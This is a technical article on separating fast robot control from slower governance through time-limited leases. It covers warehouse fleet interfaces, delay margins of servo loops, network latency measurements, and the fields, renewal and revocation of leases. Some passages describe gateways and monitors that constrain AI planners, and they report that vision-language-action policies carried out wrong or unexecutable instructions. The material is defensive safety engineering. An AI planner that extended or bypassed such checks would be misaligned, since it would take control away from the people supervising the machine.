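# Real-time control and governance as separate layers in robots and autonomous machines, and the leases that connect them

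## The two layers and the permission that passes between them

Many designs for robots and other autonomous machines split decisions between two layers that work at different speeds. The *control layer* is the software and hardware on the machine that reads sensors and commands motors at a fixed, fast rate. It decides how fast to turn a wheel or how hard to close a gripper many times a second, because a late correction can cause a fall or a collision. The *governance layer* is the slower process, human or automated, that decides what the machine may do, including whether it may do a particular job at all, given the place and the people nearby. A person may need minutes to decide that, and an automated check may have to wait for a network.

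The governance layer passes its decisions down as leases. A *lease* is permission, limited in scope and time, that expires unless the governance layer renews it. The machine can act without separate approval for every movement, but its permission still runs out if messages from the governance layer stop arriving.

### A warehouse robot loses its network

Suppose a mobile robot has to bring a loaded pallet to a packing station through an aisle where people pick goods by hand. The shift supervisor approves such trips for the afternoon, in this aisle only and at reduced speed. Those limits are the *scope* of the permission, which covers the task, place, speed, force and other bounds within which the robot may act. The supervisor does not watch each trip. A program called the fleet control applies the decision to each robot over the warehouse's wireless network.

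*Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), known as VDA 5050, is one published interface for such a warehouse. The German automotive industry association VDA developed it with the engineering association VDMA. It lets the warehouse mark the aisle as a "release" zone. The robot must request access before it enters, even if its transport order already routes it through the zone. The fleet control can grant, queue or reject the request, and a grant can carry an expiry time. If no answer arrives in time, the robot stays out.

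Once it has access, the robot drives, and the network takes no part in the steering. *Servo loops* do that work: feedback loops that repeatedly measure a joint, a wheel or the whole body and correct its motion. The navigation system in *AgenticJevNav* (2026) has a simple one. About twenty times a second it computes the forward speed, in metres per second, from the distance that remains:

$$v = \operatorname{clip}\big(0.8\,(d^* - \hat{d}),\; -0.3,\; 0.3\big)$$

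Here $d^*$ is the distance the robot should cover, $\hat{d}$ is the distance it has covered by its own measurement, and "clip" limits the speed to 0.3 metres per second. The robot drives at full speed until about 38 centimetres remain, then slows in proportion to the distance left.

In the same system, a lease for one skill, such as driving forward a set distance, lasts 12 seconds, while a single command lasts 250 milliseconds. At the speed cap, the machine can travel 3.6 metres under one lease and 7.5 centimetres under one command. Time spent waiting for the network does not extend the lease. Only a *renewal* does, which is a message the governance layer sends before the lease expires. In VDA 5050, the fleet control renews a lease by sending its response again with a later expiry time.

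Suppose the wireless network fails while the robot is halfway down the aisle. Nobody can now withdraw its permission, but the lease is still valid, so the robot carries on until the expiry time. *Expiry* is the end of a lease through the passage of time, with no message needed. A *watchdog*, a local timer that triggers a reaction when an expected message does not arrive in time, can detect it. The *fallback* then takes over. This is behaviour that engineers prepared in advance and that runs on the robot without outside help. It aims to bring the machine to a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. For a robot with a pallet on a level floor, standing still with the brakes on is usually enough, but an arm holding a heavy part in the air needs a different response.

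VDA 5050 lets the warehouse decide how a robot inside a release zone reacts when its permission expires. The robot must report a warning and then behave as the zone's definition prescribes. A robot still outside must not enter. The expiry time matters because a lost connection alone does not stop a robot under VDA 5050. The robot keeps its order and drives on to the last point on the route that the fleet control had released.

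A *spurious stop* is a fallback that lost or late messages trigger even though nobody withdrew permission. The halt is spurious if its only cause was a crowded radio channel and the supervisor would have let the trip continue. Such a stop delays the trip, and a pallet standing across an aisle may itself be a hazard.

*Revocation* means withdrawing a lease before it expires, through a message that must reach the machine. VDA 5050 carries the fleet control's responses on a best-effort basis, so the message can be lost. The fleet control therefore has to treat a revoked permission as still in force until the robot reports the change. Otherwise, it could send a second robot into an aisle that the first has not left.

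When the network returns, messages from before the failure may arrive all at once. An *epoch number*, a counter that rises whenever authority passes to a new holder, lets the robot refuse late commands from an earlier one. This check belongs in a *gateway*, a component that receives every command and compares it with the current lease. *NavGPT-3* (2026), a navigation system with a language-model planner, similarly attaches to each command the version number of the permission behind it. The number rises whenever a permission is revoked or replaced, so a waypoint left over from before a pause has no effect. After a protective stop, the system needs an explicit reset, fresh information about its state and a new permission before it can move again.

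### Planning and governing

The split between governance and real-time control resembles another division in robotics, in which a slow planner works out the steps that will achieve a goal and a fast controller turns each step into motion. The planner and controller differ in speed, whereas the governance layer is distinguished by its power to authorise actions, which a planner can only propose.

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates three loops in a robot's software. A task loop interprets instructions and selects skills, a local loop regulates motion, and a protection path can limit or block the motors. The lease can be renewed only after a monitoring cycle finishes with valid evidence, and a new output from the AI model does not renew it. If the monitoring program freezes, the lease must expire even if a background process keeps sending heartbeat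 signals.

A faster layer can therefore have more or less authority than a slower one. A protection path is far faster than a planner and can overrule it. The robot software in *DynaHarness* (2026) lets a command take effect only while its lease is valid and the robot keeps passing a safety check that runs fifty times a second. In NavGPT-3, only the planner decides that the robot has reached its goal, but detecting an obstacle can end the permission to move without waiting for the planner.

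The difference between planning and governing is somewhat harder to see in the warehouse, because the fleet control does both. It plans routes, and it governs by granting access to zones. Under VDA's rule, a vehicle with an order through the aisle must still request access, which keeps the two jobs separate even within one program.

An AI model that plans a robot's work belongs on the governed side of this line. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, write the relation as

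$$E_t = \mathcal{GOV}(\mathcal{P}_t,\, C_i,\, \Pi_t,\, \Gamma_t,\, \Omega_t)$$

where $E_t$ is the action that the robot really executes at time $t$. It depends on the AI agent's proposal $\mathcal{P}_t$, the packaged skill $C_i$ that would carry it out, the policies in force $\Pi_t$, the context $\Gamma_t$ (including who holds authority) and live observations $\Omega_t$. A planner with authority of its own would reduce this to $E_t = \mathcal{P}_t$. Because observations enter the formula, the answer can change while the robot is moving, and Qin and colleagues require the checks to continue after the action has begun.

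Present systems are a poor basis for a planner that judges for itself what it should leave alone. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) studies vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot motion. Two such policies executed the instruction of a different task in 92 to 96% of episodes, and when an instruction specified nothing executable in the scene, they carried out some task anyway. An interlock that only checked whether a command was present allowed all of these actions. It also checked only once, after which the policy could act for minutes. The paper concludes that the guarantee against such actions must come from outside the policy.

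Better models may well refuse more often, which would weaken a case based on these figures alone. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, instead bases its argument on the difference between capability and permission. Capability is a property of the machine, whereas permission also depends on its surroundings, including the rules that apply there, the people present and the arrangements for oversight. A robot that is authorised to work on its own in a warehouse, and does so well, is not thereby authorised to work with the same autonomy in a care home, even though its skill is the same in both places, and improving that skill would not change this.

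Other designs divide authority more finely. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026), which deals with groups of robots, separates the rights to request an action, to execute it, and to override the receiving robot's own decisions. In this design, if robot A has authority over B, and B over C, A does not automatically have authority over C. In *RegenHarness*, a control system for robots with AI planners, later components may not relax a safety veto that an earlier one has imposed (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026).

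### Emergency stops, standing permissions and single approvals

When someone presses an emergency stop button or a cable in its circuit breaks, the machine's stop function responds, whatever permission the machine holds. A lease has no comparable way to stop the machine before it expires. If a picker steps in front of the robot with nine seconds left, the lease still allows nine more seconds of motion, so the robot's own sensors and stopping functions have to protect the picker. Wang and colleagues describe their lease as coordination data, "not a physical emergency stop", and VDA excludes safety requirements from its interface. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. By that definition, a lease's expiry is a safety function if people in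 the aisle rely on it for their safety, and it needs to be engineered as one.

Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, provides the lease and the stop as separate services. In Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, a lease gives one client at a time ownership of the robot and the right to command it. If that client is unreachable for long enough, the lease goes stale and another client may take it. The stop in Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* relies on a second keep-alive mechanism. This kind of ownership determines who may command the robot but not what the robot may do, so a full lease also needs a scope.

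A standing permission, such as an ordinary key to a building, lasts until someone withdraws it. On a networked machine, the withdrawal is a message, and the fault that makes it urgent may also block it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that change after their approval, instead requires "authorization continuity". Whenever the system executes a protected action, at least one lease live at that moment must by itself be valid for the whole action. Suppose the warehouse robot holds a lease to carry heavy pallets in the storage hall and another to drive empty through the picking aisle. If it could combine them, it could take a heavy pallet through the aisle, which neither lease permits.

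At the opposite extreme, the governance layer approves every command. The machine never acts on old permission, but the governance layer has to answer within every control cycle, which lasts only 50 milliseconds even in AgenticJevNav's relatively slow loop. Some designs approve whole movements instead. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026), a gateway for an excavator issues a lease for one planned movement. At dispatch, the gateway checks that the lease is still valid and that the joints have not drifted beyond a tolerance, then uses up the lease before releasing the movement. Supervision then continues at bounded intervals, without a new approval for each motor command.

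### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Claims about such designs rest on very different kinds of support. A calculation shows whether a design can work with its stated numbers. For example, the 3.6 metres above is correct as long as the machine stays within its speed cap and the clock is accurate. Measured inputs need care because the longest delay in a finite test may not be the longest one possible, as the monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory warns.

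Qin and colleagues prove by contradiction that no request reaches the robot without passing an admission gate and a policy check. The proof assumes that these two checks form the only channel to the robot. If the robot also had a forgotten maintenance port, requests could reach it unchecked through that port, even though the proof would still be correct under its assumption.

In simulation, researchers can repeatedly cut the network or corrupt a sensor without hurting anyone, but they learn only about the conditions they modelled. Qin and colleagues report that their framework caught 61.3% of violations during execution. That figure mostly reflects the simulation's settings, which gave the detector a preset chance of noticing each violation, 60% on average. The more informative result is that, with a detector of that quality, unsafe actions continued in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100%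 without the framework. Tests that connect the robot's real electronics to a simulated body can also expose a slow watchdog. The Shanghai team insists on physical trials to test the friction of a gripper or the stopping response of the complete machine.

Wang and colleagues document a real-world deployment in which a four-legged robot navigated a warehouse in response to a spoken request, inspected an area, sent a message, returned and reported aloud. The run is good evidence that the parts can work together, but it does not establish a failure rate. If no lease expired during the run, it also did not test the fallback.

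Incident reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to model. They seldom record how many uneventful hours preceded each accident, so they show that a failure can happen but give little indication of how often. They also tend to miss cases in which a fallback worked, since nobody was hurt. European Union machinery law partly addresses this by requiring the European Commission, when it assesses the risk of a category of machines, to consider serious "close calls" as well as accidents, along with at least four years of data on accidents and damage to health.

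## Timing calculations: why approval cannot sit inside the servo loop

A servo loop always acts on slightly old information, because the sensor takes time to measure, the processor takes time to compute, and the joint moves a little before the motor responds. Waiting for approval of every command would add to this delay. A short calculation from control theory shows how much delay a loop can tolerate.

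### What a delay costs a feedback loop

When a joint swings back and forth around its target, the controller pushes it back. A push that comes slightly late still points towards the target for most of the swing, but one that comes half a swing late points away from it, and the swings grow. Engineers express this lateness as an angle, the *phase lag*, in which a full swing back and forth is 360° and half a swing is 180°.

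Even without a delay, the motor and the joint's inertia use up part of the 180°. The rest is the *phase margin*. Engineers measure it at the *crossover frequency*, where a disturbance travels once around the loop and returns at the same strength. This is roughly the frequency of the fastest motion the loop can still correct. The course notes *Stability margins* describe the margin as how much more lag the loop can tolerate at this frequency before it reaches the boundary of stability.

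A pure delay leaves the strength of a signal unchanged and adds lag in proportion to frequency:

$$\varphi = 360^\circ \times f_c \times \tau$$

Here $f_c$ is the crossover frequency in hertz and $\tau$ is the delay in seconds. For a loop with a 10 Hz crossover, a delay of 1 millisecond adds 3.6° of phase lag and a delay of 20 milliseconds adds 72°. The University of Illinois' *Lecture 16C* gives the rule of thumb that a loop should stay stable when its phase varies by 45° either way. With exactly that margin, this loop can take 12.5 milliseconds of extra delay before it becomes unstable, and it will overshoot and ring at delays well below that.

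A designer can make a loop more tolerant of delay by slowing it down. At a crossover of 1 Hz, the same 20 milliseconds add only 7.2° of phase lag. In *Delay and delay margin*, an exercise from the same course, raising a controller's gain tenfold moves the crossover from about 0.08 to 0.8 Hz and reduces the delay that the loop can tolerate from 3.49 seconds to 0.296 seconds. A slow loop may be acceptable for a pump that fills a tank, but for a machine that can fall over, the speed of the fall limits how slow the loop can be.

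### A standing robot that begins to fall

Take a standing robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above its ankles, and treat it as a single mass on a rigid rod. This is an inverted pendulum. The further it leans, the harder gravity pulls it over, so the lean grows faster and faster. For small angles, a robot that starts from rest at an angle $\theta_0$ and does nothing about it leans by

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh(t/T), \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{0.9}{9.81}} \approx 0.30 \text{ s}$$

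After a slow start, the angle grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.30 seconds. A lean of 1° becomes 1.5° after 0.3 seconds, 2.7° after half a second and about 14° after one second. The formula treats gravity's pull as proportional to the angle, an approximation that is still accurate to about 1% at 14°.

By then, it is too late to recover without a step. In the same linear model, a robot whose feet reach 15 centimetres ahead of its ankles can right itself by pressing down with its toes only if it starts within about 0.68 seconds. A real robot can also bend at the hips or swing its arms, which gives it some more time.

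These times are much longer than 12.5 milliseconds, and one late command would not topple the robot. After 100 milliseconds without control, its lean has grown only from 1° to 1.06°. Per-command approval is more damaging because it delays every correction, including the corrections of earlier corrections. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, calculate what this does to a person who balances a stick on one hand. Whatever linear controller does the balancing, it amplifies measurement errors at some frequency by a factor of at least

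$$e^{\tau/T}$$

where $\tau$ is the total delay from measurement to action and $T$ is the time constant of the fall. (This is their bound for a light stick and a person who looks at a point high enough on it.) With the robot's 0.30 seconds, a delay of 20 milliseconds gives a factor of 1.07, which is harmless. A delay of 300 milliseconds gives 2.7. A delay of one second gives 27, so a measurement error of 1 millimetre at the worst frequency makes the body sway by at least 27 millimetres.

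People balance sticks with a delay of about 0.3 seconds, the typical human value that Leong and Doyle take from earlier studies. A robot this tall can therefore tolerate such a delay, but with little margin for other problems. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, prove that for unstable systems there is a delay beyond which no controller of the ordinary linear, time-invariant kind can keep the system stable.

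### How fast present robots run their loops

Makers of humanoid robots already separate slow reasoning from fast motion, purely for speed. Figure AI's *Helix*, which announced the company's first model with this split, says that models that understand images and language are general but slow, while policies that control movement are fast but narrow. Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three levels. The slowest interprets scenes and instructions, the middle one turns perception into joint targets 200 times a second, and the lowest handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, a secondary source, says the slow level of the first Helix runs 7 to 9 times a second.

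*SENTINEL* (2025) tests a model that turns language directly into whole-body motion on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with a 20-millisecond control cycle. One run of the model takes 16 or 26 milliseconds, depending on its settings. A simulator can pause while the model computes, but the real robot keeps executing the last action until the next one is ready. *$\omega$-0* (2026), another humanoid model, takes about 140 milliseconds per run. It predicts 25 actions at a time, and the robot executes eight of them before the model processes a new image.

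Machines worn on the body also need fast loops. Chang (2026), in *Software Architectures for Enhanced Physical Human-Robot Interaction and Mixed Reality-based Rehabilitation*, reports control rates of 250 Hz for a shoulder exoskeleton and 500 Hz for a wearable arm exoskeleton.

| Machine or model | What the loop does | Rate | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 02 (Figure AI) | Balance and contact | 1,000 Hz | 1 ms |
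| Wearable arm exoskeleton (Chang) | Control of the worn arm | 500 Hz | 2 ms |
| Shoulder exoskeleton (Chang) | Control of the worn joint | 250 Hz | 4 ms |
| Helix 02 (Figure AI) | Joint targets from perception | 200 Hz | 5 ms |
| Unitree G1 (*SENTINEL*) | Whole-body control | 50 Hz | 20 ms |
| First Helix, slow level (Curiosity) | Scene and language | 7–9 Hz | 111–143 ms |
| Humanoid model (*$\omega$-0*) | Predicting the next actions | about 7 Hz | 140 ms |

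An approval that fits within a control cycle can still degrade a robot's performance. The robot arm in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receives a new action ten times a second. Its total delay is about 40 milliseconds, including 30 from the cameras and 5 from the neural network. When the researchers artificially raised the network's delay to 60 milliseconds, the total rose to roughly 95 milliseconds, just within the 100-millisecond cycle, but the arm began to jitter and its performance fell substantially. Its training had not included varying delays, so a policy trained with them might cope better.

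### How long an answer takes

*PhyAI* (2026), a system for running robot models on the machine or in the cloud, divides the time from observation to action into five parts: observing, transferring data, waiting in a queue, running the model and handing the result to the controller. A remote approval would go through much the same stages, with the decision in place of the model run, so a faster decision would shorten only one of them.

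Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, measured the delay in the network part of an industrial control chain that ran from a wireless sensor through a gateway to a controller. They compared Ethernet cable, Wi-Fi 6 and private 5G over 10,000 cycles each, in an office where other Wi-Fi networks were active. Encryption added little delay. The safety protocol added more because it confirms that the channel works with a request and a response, which an approval would also need. On 5G, adding the protocol raised the average delay from 15.36 to 27.02 milliseconds.

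Messages take longer over longer distances. In *ReDrone5G* (2026), a field trial of remotely controlled drones, a control message and its reply took an average of 67.5 milliseconds over a private 5G network and 98 milliseconds over a public one.

A governance layer might also use a large AI model to judge commands. Published times for robot-control models suggest how long this could take, although these models produce actions and do not approve them. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) measured 261.9 milliseconds from request to returned actions on a real robot with a single graphics card. *vla.cpp* (2026) ran one model on the same cup-moving task with four computing set-ups and measured round trips from 111.4 milliseconds to 3.65 seconds. The arm waited for each new batch of 25 actions, so the slowest set-up cut the arm's effective rate from the intended 20 actions per second to five.

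Running the model on the robot eliminates network delay but not computation time. Google DeepMind (2026) offers an on-device model because many robots need to work without network latency or an internet connection. For the earlier version, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* reports a full cycle from perception to action of 250 milliseconds. *ZeroWBC* (2026), a study of humanoid motion, reports an end-to-end time of close to 400 milliseconds with a vision-language model, which its developers judged too slow for feedback control. They have the model generate a whole motion in advance for a mostly static scene, and a faster controller tracks it.

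A person needs at least 0.3 seconds to respond, even when they are already watching the stick and only have to move a hand. A supervisor has to notice a request, read it and decide, which takes seconds at best.

The table converts these delays into phase lag for a loop with its crossover at 10 Hz, which can spare about 45°.

| Process | Typical delay | Slow cases | Lag at 10 Hz, typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
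| Checking a message's authentication code on a small processor (Beuster and colleagues) | 0.36 ms | not separately measured | 1.3° |
| Safety message over Ethernet (Beuster and colleagues) | 4.12 ms | 9.80 ms (longest of 10,000) | 15° |
| The same over Wi-Fi 6 | 5.45 ms | 76.81 ms (longest of 10,000) | 20° |
| The same over private 5G | 30.88 ms | 59.44 ms (longest of 10,000) | 111° |
| Drone control over private 5G (*ReDrone5G*) | 67.5 ms | 76 ms (slowest 1%) | 243° |
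| Drone control over public 5G (*ReDrone5G*) | 98 ms | 175 ms (slowest 1%) | 353° |
| Large model on one graphics card (*From Pixels to Actions*) | 261.9 ms | not given | 943° |
| Human hand responding to sight (Leong and Doyle) | 300 ms | not given | 1,080° |

No networked answer in the table would arrive within the 1-millisecond cycle that Helix 02 uses for balance. The case against networked approval is weaker for a 50 Hz loop, where even the slowest Ethernet message arrived within half a cycle, though that delay would use up 35° of phase margin. A nearby automated approver, connected by cable, could therefore conceivably work for a slow-moving machine, but on a bad cycle it would use up most of the margin. A human, a large model or a distant server would clearly be too slow.

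### Why the slowest answer matters more than the average

Beuster and colleagues report an average Wi-Fi delay of 5.45 milliseconds, which is far lower than their average for 5G and fits well within a 20-millisecond cycle. But the longest Wi-Fi delay spans almost four cycles, during which the controller would have nothing approved to send.

Even rare delays like these occur often in a servo loop because it runs so many cycles. If one message in 10,000 is delayed by 77 milliseconds, a robot that sends one message per cycle will encounter such a delay about every 200 seconds at 50 Hz, or every ten seconds at 1,000 Hz. *Performance Evaluation of Parallel Wi-Fi Redundancy with Deferral Techniques* (2025) argues for percentiles for this reason. In its measurements, the slowest 0.1% of packets on each of two Wi-Fi links took more than 17 milliseconds. Neither link alone would suit a process that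 needs its packets within 5 milliseconds and can tolerate one miss in a thousand.

A timing budget for a control loop therefore contains only maximum values. *Physical AI* gives this condition for a loop that repeats at a fixed period:

$$C_{\max} + B_{\max} + J_{\max} < T_{\text{deadline}} \le T_c$$

$C_{\max}$ is the longest time for computing and for reading and writing data, $B_{\max}$ is the longest wait caused by other programs, and $J_{\max}$ is the largest variation in when the cycle starts. Their sum must stay below the deadline, which cannot be later than the end of the control period $T_c$. An approval inside the loop would add the longest network delay and the longest decision time to this sum, and nobody can specify a maximum decision time for a human supervisor.

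Large models are also hard to schedule because their running time depends on the input and has no tight bound that can be calculated in advance, as *Harness Engineering for Physical AI* (Lee, Chae and Park, 2026) points out. Queueing can add a delay that testing the model alone would not reveal. *Physical AI* gives an example in which a model takes only 5 milliseconds to run, but its input has already waited 100 milliseconds, so the resulting action may be unusable.

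Variation in the delay, called *jitter*, is a separate problem. A controller can compensate for a constant delay by predicting where the joint will be when the command takes effect. If the delay varies between messages, the prediction is wrong by a different amount each time. The receiver could make the delay constant by holding each message until the maximum delay has passed, but then every message would be as late as the slowest one.

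Jitter also makes it hard to choose a watchdog's time limit. In the test, a limit of 65 milliseconds would have caused at least one spurious stop over Wi-Fi and none over 5G, even though Wi-Fi was about five times faster on average. Beuster and colleagues conclude that private 5G may suit safety functions better than Wi-Fi. The test was somewhat biased toward that conclusion, because the surrounding office networks interfered mainly with the Wi-Fi link. They also describe the 5G delay as bounded, but 10,000 cycles with a single device cannot establish a bound. They have not yet tested the system under heavy load.

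*Empirical Analysis of 5G TDD Patterns Configurations for Industrial Automation Traffic* (2025) puts 5G delays at a few to several hundred milliseconds, compared with hundreds of microseconds for the wired bridges used in time-critical factory networks. *Det-5G* (2026) cites an industry example of motion control that requires delivery within 1 millisecond and 99.9999% availability. It calculates that if only one cycle in a million may fail, a 5G radio cycle would take between 2.1 and 3.25 milliseconds with one intermediate radio setting, depending on the transmission scheme. Only finer-grained settings reach 1 millisecond, and that figure does not include the time needed to make a decision.

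### What the machine can check in every cycle

The machine can still enforce limits in every cycle if it already has the supervisor's decision stored. In the warehouse, that decision depends on information from outside the robot, such as who is working in the aisle that afternoon, but the result is only an expiry time, a speed cap and a zone boundary. A local gateway can check each command against these values without sending a message.

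Such a comparison takes a short and nearly constant time, so engineers can establish its maximum and include it in $C_{\max}$. The authentication check that Beuster and colleagues measured took an extra 0.36 milliseconds on a small wireless processor. In a 10 Hz loop, that delay adds 1.3° of phase lag. In a loop that runs 1,000 times a second, the check would take up more than a third of each cycle, but the robot needs to authenticate a lease only when it arrives and can then just compare numbers. The excavator gateway described earlier also runs its checks locally, but at dispatch rather than for each motor command.

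Lee and colleagues propose building such a gate into robot middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's programs. Before each output of an AI model reached the motors, the gate would check whether the value was in its permitted range, whether the data behind it was fresh and whether the robot was in a suitable operating state. If the checks failed, control would pass to a simpler controller that engineers had already verified. They report no measurements of the complete mechanism. ROS 2, the widely used middleware they want to extend, can report a missed deadline but does not itself pass control to a fallback, so each development team has to write that part.

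By the phase-lag formula, a controller can run remotely if the loop is slow enough and the network is good enough. *Real-World Deployment of a 5G-Connected Edge-Controlled Aerial Robot in Industrial Subterranean Mines* (2026) describes a drone whose controller sent its commands over 5G. The measured delays stayed within the range in which the loop was stable, but the mine had its own 5G coverage and the controller ran on computers at the site. A person selected the drone's waypoints but did not approve each command, so approval stayed outside the loop.

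Robots can tolerate much longer delays if they keep part of the control on board. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) placed a large model on a separate computer and left a smaller network beside the robot arm to process current images and choose actions. With an extra second of delay between the two computers, the arm put a toy bear into a box in eight of ten trials with a fixed target and seven of ten with a moving one. A competing method failed in all twenty trials. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

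Pausing the robot until an answer arrives is a poor alternative. *VLALagBench* (2026) tested this on targets moving at 10 centimetres a second, with a model delay of 200 milliseconds. In one task, the robot succeeded 48.5% of the time when it paused for each new set of actions, and 81.5% of the time when it continued with its earlier actions while the same model computed. A robot can continue only until it runs out of actions. In *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026), which varied the simulated network delay from 25 to 500 milliseconds in each direction, this happened more often as the delay grew.

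A lease grants permission in advance, so, like a planned action, it can go out of date. The local gateway can hold a robot to 0.3 metres per second in every cycle, but it cannot detect that the supervisor has changed her mind.

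## Design documents: what a lease contains and how it is granted, renewed and ended

The lease comes from the computer file systems of the 1980s. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) dealt with workstations that kept local copies of files from a shared server. Reading a local copy was faster than fetching the file again, but if one workstation changed the file, the others could keep using an old version. Gray and Cheriton therefore gave each copy a lease with a time limit. Until the lease expired, a workstation could use its copy without checking with the server. If another workstation tried to change the file before then, the server had to get the holder's permission or delay the change until the lease expired.

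Study notes on *Leases* put the recommended term at about ten seconds, so a crashed workstation could block a change for roughly that long at most. Such failures caused delays but never wrong data, provided that broken machines stopped sending messages rather than sending false ones. According to the notes, the clocks also had to agree closely. *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) traces the idea from *Leases* to Chubby, a lock service that coordinates large groups of computers, and to databases in which one computer holds a lease as leader and answers queries without consulting the others.

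A robot is harder to govern by lease than a workstation. A workstation whose lease expires only has to stop reading its copy, whereas a robot may be moving or holding a load at that moment. Software can discard a half-finished change to a file, but as *Physical AI* points out, restoring an earlier software version does not separate out a reagent that was added by mistake. Even in ordinary software, according to *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), expiry does not undo an effect a program has already dispatched. A robot lease therefore has to prevent unauthorised motion, and the robot needs a fallback for motion already under way.

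### From request to fresh authorisation

*Physical AI* works through these steps for a laboratory robot that moves a capped vial from one holder to another. The example illustrates a proposed design, and the monograph reports no field trial of it.

The request specifies the vial, both holders, the robot's calibration and the longest time the task may take. It also has an identification number. If the same number arrives twice, perhaps because the first reply was lost, the robot reports on the existing transfer instead of starting a second one.

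The system then checks that the vial is in the first holder, the second holder is empty, the measured positions are recent and the gripper suits the load. If any of these facts is unknown, it inspects the scene again or rejects the request. It also reserves the arm, the gripper and the space they will move through. If it cannot reserve all three, it releases any it has reserved.

If the checks succeed, the *executor*, the program on the robot that runs its skills, issues a lease with a deadline on its own clock. It then acts as the gateway. Each command has a deadline too, and the executor applies a command at time $t$ only if

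$$t < \min(D_{\text{lease}},\, D_{\text{command}}), \qquad D_{\text{command}} \le t_s + A_{\max} - \varepsilon$$

Here $t_s$ is the time at which the sensor took the measurement behind the command, $A_{\max}$ is the maximum allowed age of that measurement, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible error in converting the sensor's time to the executor's clock. Suppose a camera took an image at 8.00 seconds, the age limit is 0.5 seconds and the clock error is at most 0.02 seconds. The command expires at 8.48 seconds. If the lease ends at 8.30 seconds, that earlier deadline applies, and the executor must refuse a movement that would last until 8.40 seconds.

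The two deadlines guard against different faults. A command can use a fresh image after the task is no longer wanted, or an image that is too old while the task still has permission. The rule that new output from an AI model cannot renew a lease prevents a model stuck in a loop from extending its own permission by sending more commands.

Before accepting a *renewal*, the executor checks that the message concerns the right skill, comes from the current supervising program, arrives in the right order and is recent. It can test recency with a challenge, in which it sends a fresh value, starts a timer and accepts only a reply that contains the value and arrives in time. A renewal delayed for half a minute in a network queue then has no effect.

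*Nexus* (2026), a system that connects AI agents to services and devices, tested lease renewal and expiry in software. A program on a network router held a list of routes to services, each with a five-second lease. When the leases were renewed every two seconds, the routes were present in all 240 checks. When renewal stopped, each route was gone by the first check after the deadline, 5.0 to 5.3 seconds after registration. The checks ran only every half second, so the result is consistent with expiry at five seconds but does not measure its precision. The test also covered only list entries, which can simply be deleted, whereas a moving machine may need to brake when its lease ends.

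A *revocation* message can get lost, so sending one is not enough. *When Does Authorization End?* (2026), a software study of how to end permissions that programs may still be using, requires the revoking side either to wait for the lease to end or to raise the epoch number first. Raising the number is faster, but it works only if the component that carries out the commands already has the new number.

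*Physical AI* requires the executor to have begun its fallback by *expiry*, so the executor must allow time to detect the deadline and switch over. The fallback may finish after expiry. A robot that travels at 0.3 metres per second and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, for example, needs another 0.6 seconds and 9 centimetres to stop. If the fleet control sent a second robot into the aisle at the instant of expiry, the first could still be moving. *Physical AI* therefore has the supervising program wait, after a cancellation, for a final report and physical evidence before it gives the arm or the space to another task.

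The robot needs new authorisation to resume, and a late reply cannot restore the expired lease, because somebody may have moved the vial in the meantime, or the robot may have set it down just before the connection failed. If no report of success arrived, the supervising program has to treat the outcome as unknown and check the holders before trying again, since repeating a command that was carried out but never acknowledged could double a dose.

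*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to engineering software. In one of its test cases, a simulation job had finished, but its permission had expired, so the result had to be readmitted before anyone could use it. Requiring readmission wastes computing time if nothing has changed. On a robot, the equivalent is a pause and another inspection, which seems reasonable when the alternative is to act on a scene that may have changed.

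### The fields of a lease

*HearthNet* (2026), a system in which AI agents control household devices, lists seven fields for an "actuation lease": the agent that receives it, the device, the permitted operation with its parameter limits, the version of the system's recorded state, the policy version, the expiry time and a written reason for later audits. The software in front of each device rejects a command if its lease is missing, expired, out of scope or based on an outdated version.

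HearthNet's lease has no field for place, because a lamp or a thermostat hardly needs one. It also has no field for the issuer, because a single coordinating agent grants every lease. A fleet of mobile robots with several possible supervisors needs both fields. The table applies the fields to the warehouse robot with its pallet.

| Field | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Robot 14 | Another robot can use a copy of the lease, even if it has weaker brakes |
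| Task | Carry one pallet to the packing station | The robot can use permission for a delivery to start a different job |
| Place | Aisle 6 | The robot can take a route that nobody has checked for people |
| Limits | At most 0.3 m/s | The robot can drive through the picking aisle at full speed |
| Expiry | 12 seconds after the request | The permission lasts until a revocation message arrives, which may never happen |
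| Issuer | Fleet control, with a signature | The robot cannot distinguish a real lease from one that an intruder has made up |
| Epoch number | 8 | A delayed command from an earlier controller can take effect under a newer lease |

*ACLE-MCP* (2026), a design for AI models that use remote software tools, gives similar reasons for several of these fields. If a lease is bound to its sender, a thief cannot use a copy. If it is also bound to one request and one state, nobody can use permission for one order to act on another. The checks must all finish before the protected action starts, and there must be no other route to that action.

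A narrower lease is safer but expires or becomes unusable more often. The excavator's gateway uses the narrowest kind, a one-use lease for one exact movement. A lease for "warehouse work" would rarely need replacing, but it would permit so much that the supervisor could no longer predict what she was approving.

### Grants for one robot, one task class and one site

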